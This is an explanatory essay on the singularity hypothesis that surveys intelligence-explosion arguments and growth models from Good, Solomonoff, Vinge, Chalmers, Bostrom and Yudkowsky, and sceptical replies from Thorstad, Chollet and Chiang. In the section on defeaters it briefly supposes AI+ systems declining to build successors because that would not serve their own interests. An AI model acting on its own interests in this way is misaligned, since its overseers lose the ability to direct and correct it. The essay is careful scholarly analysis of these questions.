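# The singularity hypothesis and the argument that humans have never built an intelligence equal to their own

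## What the singularity hypothesis claims and where the doubt begins

The singularity hypothesis claims that once machines become good at designing machines, they will before long be so far ahead of humans that human history could not continue on its old course. Its supporters argue that a machine as able as one good artificial intelligence (AI) researcher would help to build a better machine, which would do the same with more skill, and so on. People who reject the hypothesis do so for several quite different reasons. A common one is that humans have tried for decades to build their intellectual equal and no individual has succeeded, so a machine that merely equals a human may not succeed either.

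One more good researcher would change very little, since the leading AI companies already employ thousands. But the owner of a program can run many copies of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider AI systems that reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that a single leading developer's computing hardware could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The question is therefore about a huge staff whose members are no better than the people already doing the work. This prospect is also less remote than it used to be, because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to the same paper.

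### The meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being finite or well defined, as 1/(1 − t) does when t reaches 1. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological change that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word in 1983 and popularized it with a later essay. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings the word has since acquired. Some have little in common, such as progress that becomes infinite at a finite date and the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.

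Sandberg finds three main groups among the nine. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had described the same three in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), giving each a core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

People associate the inventor Ray Kurzweil with the "accelerating change" sense of the singularity. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so change is faster today than it was 500 years ago. In the strong form, technology follows curves so smooth that a forecaster can use them to predict when AI will arrive.

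A second group of writers means by "singularity" a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls it a point where "our models must be discarded". The strong form of this claim rests on the idea that nobody can foresee the moves of a much better player. Anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

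The remaining sense, the intelligence explosion, is the one at issue in the singularity hypothesis. Intelligence produces technology. If technology can produce minds smarter than the smartest existing humans, those minds can produce better technology of the same kind, and the process repeats. In the strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

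Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together even though the strong claims contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than humans. Nobody can make that forecast if the horizon is real, and progress would be faster than forecast if the explosion is real. Mixing the ideas also makes it unclear which claim the evidence supports. A century of falling prices for computation is good evidence of accelerating change, but it doesn't show whether a machine could design a better machine.

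### Human-level AI and what might come after it

Human-level AI is a system that does roughly every intellectual task about as well as a capable human. Many authors call something close to this "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they set different thresholds for it. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the best-known philosophical treatment of the subject, requires only a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories.

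Some authors think the comparison is confused. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "the level of a human" has no fixed reference point because humans differ so much in upbringing, schooling and access to tools. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so makes a poor standard for general intelligence.

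Where the bar is set matters a good deal for the question about the AI researcher. The average human cannot do AI research, and neither can most well-educated adults. A machine could therefore meet Chalmers's standard, or score 100% on the Hendrycks scale, and still be useless for designing its successor. A machine might also do excellent AI research while failing tests of hearing or musical judgment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the bar most directly relevant to the loop, defining research as "automatable" when AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost.

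The usual terms for machines above the human level are older. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term "ultraintelligent machine" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Later writers mostly say "superintelligence". Chalmers roughly defines it as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He also distinguishes an intermediate stage, a machine more intelligent than any human but not vastly so.

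In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, so that each generation is better at making the next. This process would lead from one stage to the next. Cunningham and colleagues found that some authors apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost everything since the first tools, while others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In the broad sense, the process is common and has not caused an intelligence explosion, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips.

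An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a far more demanding standard. The singularity hypothesis adds a claim about the outcome. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes it as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and the continuity of human history breaks. An explosion that stalled after eight months, with machines somewhat better than the best human experts, would meet Chan and colleagues' definition but fall well short of the hypothesis Thorstad describes.

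### How fast is an explosion?

These claims depend on the shape of a growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage itself rises as the quantity grows, fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. All three start at 1 in the table.

| Years elapsed | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Hyperbolic (each doubling takes half as long as the last) |
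|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | 11.3 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 13.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic column is the slowest of the three for most of the first three years, and it overtakes the exponential column less than four months before the end. Someone who saw only the first two years would have little reason to expect the growth that follows.

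The singularity hypothesis has the same schedule as an old thought experiment about computer speed, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky. In it, computing speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, and human-level AI systems take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the total time approaches four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because a faster machine isn't necessarily smarter.

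One equation covers every column. Sandberg writes it as

X′ = g·X^φ

where X is the level of knowledge or capability, X′ is how fast it is growing, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how much the existing level helps or hinders further growth. With φ = 0 the level makes no difference and growth is linear. With φ = 1 growth is exponential. Any φ above 1 gives a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the table's hyperbolic column has φ = 2. Between 0 and 1, X keeps growing by larger amounts each year, but its percentage rate falls. The models of Cunningham and colleagues have the same dividing line. If a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms raises the pace of further gains by more than 1%, with everything supplied from outside held constant, progress accelerates by itself. If it raises the pace by less than 1%, progress fizzles out.

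Authors disagree about what kind of growth the hypothesis requires. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, takes it to require only exponential growth. Thorstad points out that exponential growth can be very slow: a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. In a hyperbolic model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. After 17.9 months the machine is a thousand times as intelligent as it was at the start, and the formula reaches infinity a few days later, at 18 months. A sudden increase in the rate of exponential growth is an intermediate case. If AI capability had been doubling every year and began to double every month, a decade of progress would take ten months. Chan and colleagues would count that as an explosion, though the curve would be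 exponential both before and after the change.

Sandberg treats the infinity as a sign that the formula stops applying near that date and something else takes over. World population is the standard example. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected the hyperbolic trend forward to an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad cites United Nations projections that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve fitted the past well enough but was a bad guide to the next half-century.

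Walsh's more awkward point is that intelligence has no natural unit, so the type of growth depends on the scale used to measure it. If a researcher records the logarithm of the exponential column, the growth becomes linear. The logarithm of the hyperbolic column still goes to infinity at year four. A statement that machine intelligence is growing exponentially therefore means little until its author says what the numbers measure.

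### Two conclusions from the same record

One sentence in Vinge's essay runs together the questions of whether people can build human-level AI and whether more intelligent machines would follow. If people can create human equivalence in a machine, he writes, "there is little doubt" that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly thereafter. Sceptics often do the same when arguing the opposite. They point to the long record of failure in AI, but leave it unclear whether they mean that human-level AI will not be built, or that even if somebody builds it, it will not build something better.

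Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion gives each step its own premise, which helps to distinguish two kinds of doubt. The equivalence premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans. The extension premise is that AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow, and the amplification premise is that vastly more intelligent AI will follow soon after that. A sceptic who expects no human-level AI denies equivalence and can ignore the other two premises. Someone who doubts what human-level AI would go on to build can accept equivalence but deny extension or amplification.

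The second kind of sceptic can be right even if the first is wrong. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040, after many thousands of people have worked on it for more than eighty years. The first kind of sceptic, who said nobody would build it, would be wrong. But the new machine would have roughly the ability of one of those people, and it might not be able to do what took all of them eighty years. Copies would help, but how much is part of the dispute.

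Some authors hold this combination of views. In 2016 Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but argued in the same article against runaway growth. He thought we might have to program much of that intelligence "painfully ourselves". Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but objects to the growth in intelligence that the hypothesis assumes.

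Both doubt that improvement would be fast and sustained, but neither makes the stronger claim, which is harder to defend, that a human-level machine could build nothing better. The track-record argument does make a stronger claim. It concludes that a human-level machine could not build an intelligence equal to or above its own, because no human has done so. The AI researcher François Chollet is the best-known source of a version of this argument. A human-level machine that took thirty years to produce a slightly better successor would refute the argument's conclusion but give the singularity hypothesis almost no support.

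The two conclusions depend on different evidence. The history of attempts since the 1950s, test results for current systems and experts' forecasts of arrival dates all help in judging whether anyone will build human-level AI. That history offers only an analogy for what would happen afterwards, because no human-level machine has been built yet. More direct evidence comes from how quickly research gets harder in other fields, from growth models with measured inputs, and from experiments and company records on AI systems doing AI research. Chan and colleagues call the existing evidence of this sort preliminary and sometimes mixed, and the companies doing the work hold much of the information that would settle the matter.

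## The classic arguments for an intelligence explosion

Alan Turing was already arguing in the early 1950s that machines might overtake people. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society, supposed that thinking machines were possible and considered what would follow. His reasoning has three steps:

1. People can build machines that think.
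2. These machines will not die, and they can sharpen their wits by talking to one another.
3. So before long they will outstrip human powers.

The machines in this argument improve by learning and do not design other machines. It is also unclear why they would improve quickly, since human scientists also learn from one another, and books preserve much of their knowledge after they die.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

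I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, made machine design the centre of the argument. When Turing first wrote about thinking computers, most scientists rejected the idea. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, put this down to "primitive scientific induction", a habit of reasoning from what had thought so far to what ever could. Three years later Good gave the argument that almost every later author starts from:

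1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities (this is its definition).
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

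He doesn't explain why the machine could design something better than itself, but Chalmers does. Suppose humans designed the machine and it is a better designer than they are. It can then design a machine better than any that humans can design, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

Good's argument still has two gaps. He compares the machine with individual people, but large organizations design computers. A machine could be a better designer than every engineer at a chip company and still be worse than the company as a whole. He also says nothing about the size of each improvement. If each one is smaller than the last, the total gain might be small.

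Good's argument also doesn't apply to a machine that only equals a human. If "far surpasses" becomes "equals", the third step yields only a machine that designs as well as people already can. Yet later supporters often start from human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, describe an explosion as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. That claim needs a reason that Good did not give, and other authors have looked for one in the number of machines, their speed and the method of building them.

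### Solomonoff's growing workforce

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on getting machines to reason inductively, relied mainly on numbers. The argument of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, runs as follows:

1. Somebody will build a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in fields such as computer science.
2. Training the first machine is expensive, but its owner can cheaply copy what it has learned into others. Ten thousand copies would match the whole community of computer scientists.
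3. Computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial.
4. Cheaper computing buys more artificial computer scientists.
5. So the workforce and the rate of progress push each other up without limit.

Solomonoff turned the last three steps into two equations:

c′ = R·x

(ln x)′ = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on new machines. A is 0.1733, the value that makes computing costs halve every four years if the community stays the same size. Together the equations give

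c′ = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes growth hyperbolic, so in Solomonoff's model the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy machines equal to the entire human community, and the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, which is less than five times as long as with the full amount.

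This model does not require any machine to be smarter than a human, so it applies directly to human-level AI. Doubting that such a machine could design anything better than itself is not enough to refute the model.

The weak point of Solomonoff's argument is the assumption that twice as many researchers make computing improve twice as fast. Thorstad cites an estimate by economists that sustaining Moore's law took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. According to Solomonoff's equation, that increase should have made progress eighteen times as fast, but the pace stayed roughly the same.

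Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down. He added that falling costs had so far depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he admitted, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He claimed a growth factor of at least 100 over about 11 years, which would fit a century of scientific change into a single year.

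In an afterthought, he suggested that he might have overestimated how much hardware would be needed to match the human community. Two scientists working independently produce about twice as much as one, but scientists who communicate well produce far more, and the parts of one large machine would have complete and rapid access to each other. He gave no measurement of this effect, which would have to be large to offset the eighteenfold rise in effort.

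### Vinge and the speed of thought

Vinge relied on speed. His essay contains roughly this argument:

1. If people can create human equivalence in a machine, they can build more intelligent beings shortly afterwards.
2. When intelligence greater than human drives progress, progress will be much faster.
3. That progress will include the creation of still more intelligent beings, in still less time.
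4. So there will be a runaway.

Vinge supported the second step with an analogy to evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" scenarios in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran those simulations at much higher speeds would differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals.

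This supports the idea that a faster mind gets more done, but Vinge himself doubted that speed alone was enough to make a mind more intelligent. He called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity" and a mind that was better in kind "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A human-equivalent machine would have an advantage over the dog, since humans already do research, but the analogy doesn't show that a thousand years of human-quality thought would produce strong superhumanity.

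The essay also describes how the runaway might fail to happen. Designing better hardware might become so complex that people could not automate the work, and performance would level off. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably see this future as a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress.

### Chalmers on the step past human level

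The argument with the most carefully separated parts is Chalmers's. In his notation, AI is a machine of average human level or above, AI+ is beyond every human, and AI++ is superintelligence. His equivalence, extension and amplification premises come with time limits and a condition:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. On the same condition, AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. On the same condition, AI++ will follow soon after AI+.
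4. So, absent defeaters, superintelligence will arrive within the sum of those periods.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed.

Because it allows such long periods, the conclusion is weaker than the usual singularity hypothesis. It would hold even if AI took sixty years to go from human level to superintelligence. The economist Robin Hanson complained that it was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce superintelligence anyway. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is enough for AI+ at best.

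Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected to the evolutionary argument that intelligence might evolve on only a tiny fraction of planets, but anyone who asks how easily it evolves necessarily lives on one of them. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore poor evidence that the task is easy. Chalmers found the doubts serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

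The extension premise is the step that Good's argument lacks. Chalmers supports it like this:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve, so that it yields more intelligent systems. The second and third steps are then true by definition, and the argument depends on whether people will produce AI by such a method. Chalmers gives biological reproduction as an example of a method that isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because improving an emulation's accuracy only makes it a more faithful copy of the brain. He expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because people can usually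 improve a program or a learning algorithm after it first works.

In this argument, the people who built the AI go on improving their method, and the AI itself does not have to contribute. Even if a human-level machine could design nothing better than itself, that would not block the step to AI+.

The word "easily" in the definition is a problem, because a method that took decades of work to reach human level might be improvable only slowly and with great effort. The step is also larger than it sounds, because it goes from an average human to beyond the most intelligent one. Chalmers accepts that humans might happen to be at a limit of intelligence, or might be able to create intelligence only up to exactly their own level. He finds neither very plausible, but gives little argument beyond saying that either would be a coincidence.

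Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher among the commentators, objected that designing a mind greater than the human one would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Good had held a milder view, that designers would first need to understand more about the brain or human thought. Chalmers replied that emulation might work by brute force, without much theoretical understanding, and that machine learning and artificial evolution might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one.

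### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers makes Good's argument precise to get from AI+ to superintelligence. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. Each later system must be created by the one before it and exceed its intelligence by at least δ.

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Each system in the series will, absent defeaters, create the next.
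3. If the series never ends, there will be AI++.

The first step is true by definition. The third holds if δ is a ratio and superintelligence is some fixed multiple of human intelligence. If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations give a hundredfold increase. At two years per generation, that would take almost a century, so Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

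The second step depends on the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's premise that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, the series can level off. Suppose a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

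Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, argued that shrinking increases like these make Chalmers's argument unsound. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule them out, because each increase must be at least δ. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it doesn't resolve the real disagreement, because a sceptic can still deny that the next system in the series will exist.

As one piece of evidence for the thesis, Chalmers writes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small but led to a large difference in what they designed. Turing designed a computer, while the average human designed nothing of importance.

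Thorstad has two objections. First, Turing's success is only one data point, from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. Second, Thorstad argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. He says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Turing's achievements are also a reason to think the difference in design ability was large.

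Chalmers answers part of the second objection in his original paper, which restates the argument without the notion of intelligence. The restated argument needs some capacity G, such as programming ability, with two properties: humans can create systems with more G than they have, and increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. It also needs a capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises when G rises enough. If G is design ability, the argument no longer has to assume that intelligent people are good designers. But Thorstad points out that the Turing example still fails, because it isn't clear that the machines Turing designed had any design ability.

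Having only one data point is a harder problem. Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis to hold only for certain kinds of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. But one example from the 1930s and 1940s is still very little evidence about dozens of generations of machines. His 2012 reply, written before Thorstad's paper, adds no evidence. In it he expresses mild disappointment that none of his commentators focused on the thesis, and says that his arguments may depend largely on it.

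The same reply includes a parody that shows how much the thesis matters. A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested that Good's reasoning should also apply to teaching. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher would be better at training teachers, who would then train still better ones, producing a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and that the limits of the human brain would reduce the returns. AI design may be different because designers can change the machine's architecture, but this would need separate evidence.

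As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if machines cannot get much more intelligent, they can get faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and thinks it would be at least as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs. This argument is close to Solomonoff's and does not depend on the proportionality thesis. But it assumes that thinking was what took the time. The Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, which faster thinking could not have finished in a second.

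Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recasts the proportionality thesis as a question about how much extra thought a system gets back when it invests thought in improving itself. He represents this return with k, a symbol borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. With k below 1, self-improvement dies out, and a million machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might accomplish only slightly more than one such machine. With k slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the world's thinking. An intelligence explosion requires k well above 1 and a short delay before each return.

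The delay can matter as much as k. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a few neutrons emerged late. Without those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Likewise, a machine that improves itself by rewriting its own software gets its returns much sooner than one that must wait for a new chip factory.

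Yudkowsky's case for a high k rests partly on human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain did not get drastically harder. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection may be a poor guide to how hard engineers would find the same work. He also points out that humans never used the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas a machine could make comparable improvements to itself. This is a good reason not to treat past economic growth as an upper limit, but it doesn't give a value for k.

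### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers asks sceptics to say exactly where the process would fail. Some possible obstacles are structural, meaning that no capacity would amplify itself in the required way. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, which he calls a failure of takeoff. If the track-record argument worked, it would be a reason to expect a similar failure from a human-level machine. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

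A correlation obstacle might also arise if programming ability exploded while other abilities that people care about, such as solving social problems or making peace, hardly improved. Chalmers replies that better designers could probably build separate systems with those other abilities, but he considers it an open question how closely the abilities are correlated.

Defeaters in the strict sense are reasons why systems might not use an ability they have. Chalmers divides them into situational defeaters, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and motivational ones. In the motivational cases, people might lose interest in building AI+ or forbid it, or AI+ systems might decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realized a successor would not be in their interests.

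Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind. Vinge thought they would fail, because each advance in automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a ban would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they likewise expected that the US government would not prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first.

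The phrase "absent defeaters" makes the conclusion easier to defend but less informative. Chalmers admits that there is no sharp line between lacking a capacity and lacking the resources to use it. If a shortage of electricity or chips stopped the process after two generations, he could count the shortage as a defeater and his conclusion would still hold. Predicting whether an explosion will happen therefore also requires estimating how likely such a shortage is.

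### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom set out a more quantitative argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He relates the speed of improvement to two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. His argument, as Thorstad reports it, is then:

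1. As a system gets more intelligent, it contributes more optimization power to its own improvement.
2. Recalcitrance will stay low or fall.
3. So the rate of improvement will rise steeply, and an intelligence explosion will follow.

The formula is little more than a definition, and the conclusion depends on the assumptions about recalcitrance. The most dramatic model sets recalcitrance at 1/I, where I is the system's current intelligence, so a system becomes twice as easy to improve when its intelligence doubles. This is the hyperbolic model that Thorstad reports, in which the first doubling comes after 7.5 months and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

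These figures come out if human designers contribute a constant effort that would double the system every 18 months by itself, and the machine starts by contributing as much as they do. The equation is then

I′ = a·I·(1 + I)

with a = 0.0385 a month. The 1 in the brackets is the human effort and the I beside it is the machine's. The I outside the brackets comes from dividing by a recalcitrance of 1/I. The table shows what happens when recalcitrance behaves differently but everything else, including the initial speed, stays the same.

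| Recalcitrance as intelligence grows | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's assumption) | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | just under 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | about 2,150 years |

Bostrom argues from history that recalcitrance is falling. He asks readers to suppose that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law plus better software, while the effort put into improving them has stayed roughly constant. If the same effort produces ever larger absolute gains, recalcitrance must be falling in inverse proportion to capacity (1/I).

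Thorstad rejects both suppositions. Effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold increase in semiconductor research. Intelligence also has not kept pace with hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. When both suppositions are corrected, recalcitrance appears to have risen.

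Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, but Thorstad finds them weak. If the first human-level AI is a brain emulation, engineers might quickly find ways to simplify it. A system might absorb the entire Library of Congress, or run on more and faster hardware. Thorstad accepts that such improvements could happen but sees no reason to think they would produce superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he notes, and Bostrom concedes that improvements to emulations may soon bring diminishing returns. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that a system might cross a threshold in general reasoning and then apply that ability to itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions only restate the hope behind the singularity hypothesis.

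These objections leave little support for the top row of the table. They are less decisive against a fast but finite acceleration, because progress in the formula depends on effort as well as recalcitrance. The model ties the machine's effort to its intelligence, but its owners could also buy more computers and run more copies. Rising recalcitrance would slow progress only if it outpaced that extra effort, and we cannot determine whether it would from an estimate of how much human effort Moore's law once took.

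## The argument that no human has built an equal intelligence

The track-record argument is that because no human has built an intelligence equal to their own, a human-level machine would also fail to do so. François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, published his version in a 2017 Medium essay titled "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The essay also circulates as "The implausibility of intelligence explosion".

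### Chollet's version

Chollet's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.
2. So a single human brain can't do this in a lifetime. After billions of trials, somebody would already have done it.
3. Civilization might do it, because it combines the work of countless people over a very long time and stores the results in books, computers and mathematics.
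4. An AI that civilization produced in this way would be one more contributor to it.
5. So the AI could not, by itself, design an AI greater than itself.

Chollet therefore accepts that superhuman AI may arrive one day, but denies that it would then take over the work of improving AI and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky answered him at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The reply quotes Chollet as answering "No, no more than any of us can" to the question of whether superhuman AIs could develop AI greater than themselves.

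This conclusion goes further than the basic track-record argument, which covers only machines that equal a human. The human record is good evidence about minds at the human level, but a superhuman AI is by definition above it. Yudkowsky points out that the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, and that this was no reason to think humans would never walk on the Moon. He adds that humans are all very alike compared with the range of possible minds, since even Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. These are good objections to Chollet's last step, but not to the narrower claim that a machine at the human level would get stuck there.

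Chollet also has a general reason for treating an AI as just one more contributor. He thinks intelligence depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and tools, so nobody can raise it indefinitely by improving the brain alone. In a later interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, he said that many people today are probably as gifted as Einstein but never meet the right problem at the right time. He thinks individuals can solve only fairly narrow problems, while civilization solves the large ones.

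Yudkowsky replies that Chollet has shown only that an AI needs some experience of its environment, not how much. An AI might need time to learn to control an octopus's body, for example, but three days would hardly slow it down, and Chollet gives no reason to expect it to take three decades.

In the same interview, Chollet accepted that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that recursive self-improvement is real. He expected each improvement to expose a new bottleneck somewhere else, so the result would usually not be an explosion. More recently, The Decoder reported his view that just making models larger has run its course, and that the field is moving toward systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions. This view is about how to build capable AI and leaves open what a capable AI would build.

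### Chiang's century of work

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, the essay disputes the idea that programs could design ever better versions of themselves without end. Chiang points out that plenty of people have an IQ of 130, and some have 160, but none of them can raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100. He also argues that one human-equivalent AI working for a century would fall far short of designing a smarter AI.

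The example of the century is plausible mainly because a hundred years of one worker's time is not much. A company with a thousand researchers puts in a hundred researcher-years about every five weeks. Nobody would expect such a company to design a superhuman AI in five weeks, but it would be wrong to conclude that it never could.

Like Chollet, Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement happens in civilization as a whole, where people use existing tools to invent better ones. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply from the following week, mostly agrees with him on this but objects that "there is more than one way to Rome". Chiang says the question is whether anyone has good reason to believe in an intelligence explosion. He doesn't claim to have proved that one is impossible, so his claim is weaker than Chollet's and easier to defend.

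### Lovelace and von Neumann

Doubts about what machines can create are much older than AI research. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. If this holds for every computer, a computer can't design anything that people don't already know how to design.

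Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He answered that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from a set of instructions. He also expected people to build machines that learn, and thought their teachers would often know very little about what was going on inside them. A supporter of the track-record argument can accept all of this, and can grant a machine as much originality as any human has, but still say that this isn't enough to build an equal intelligence.

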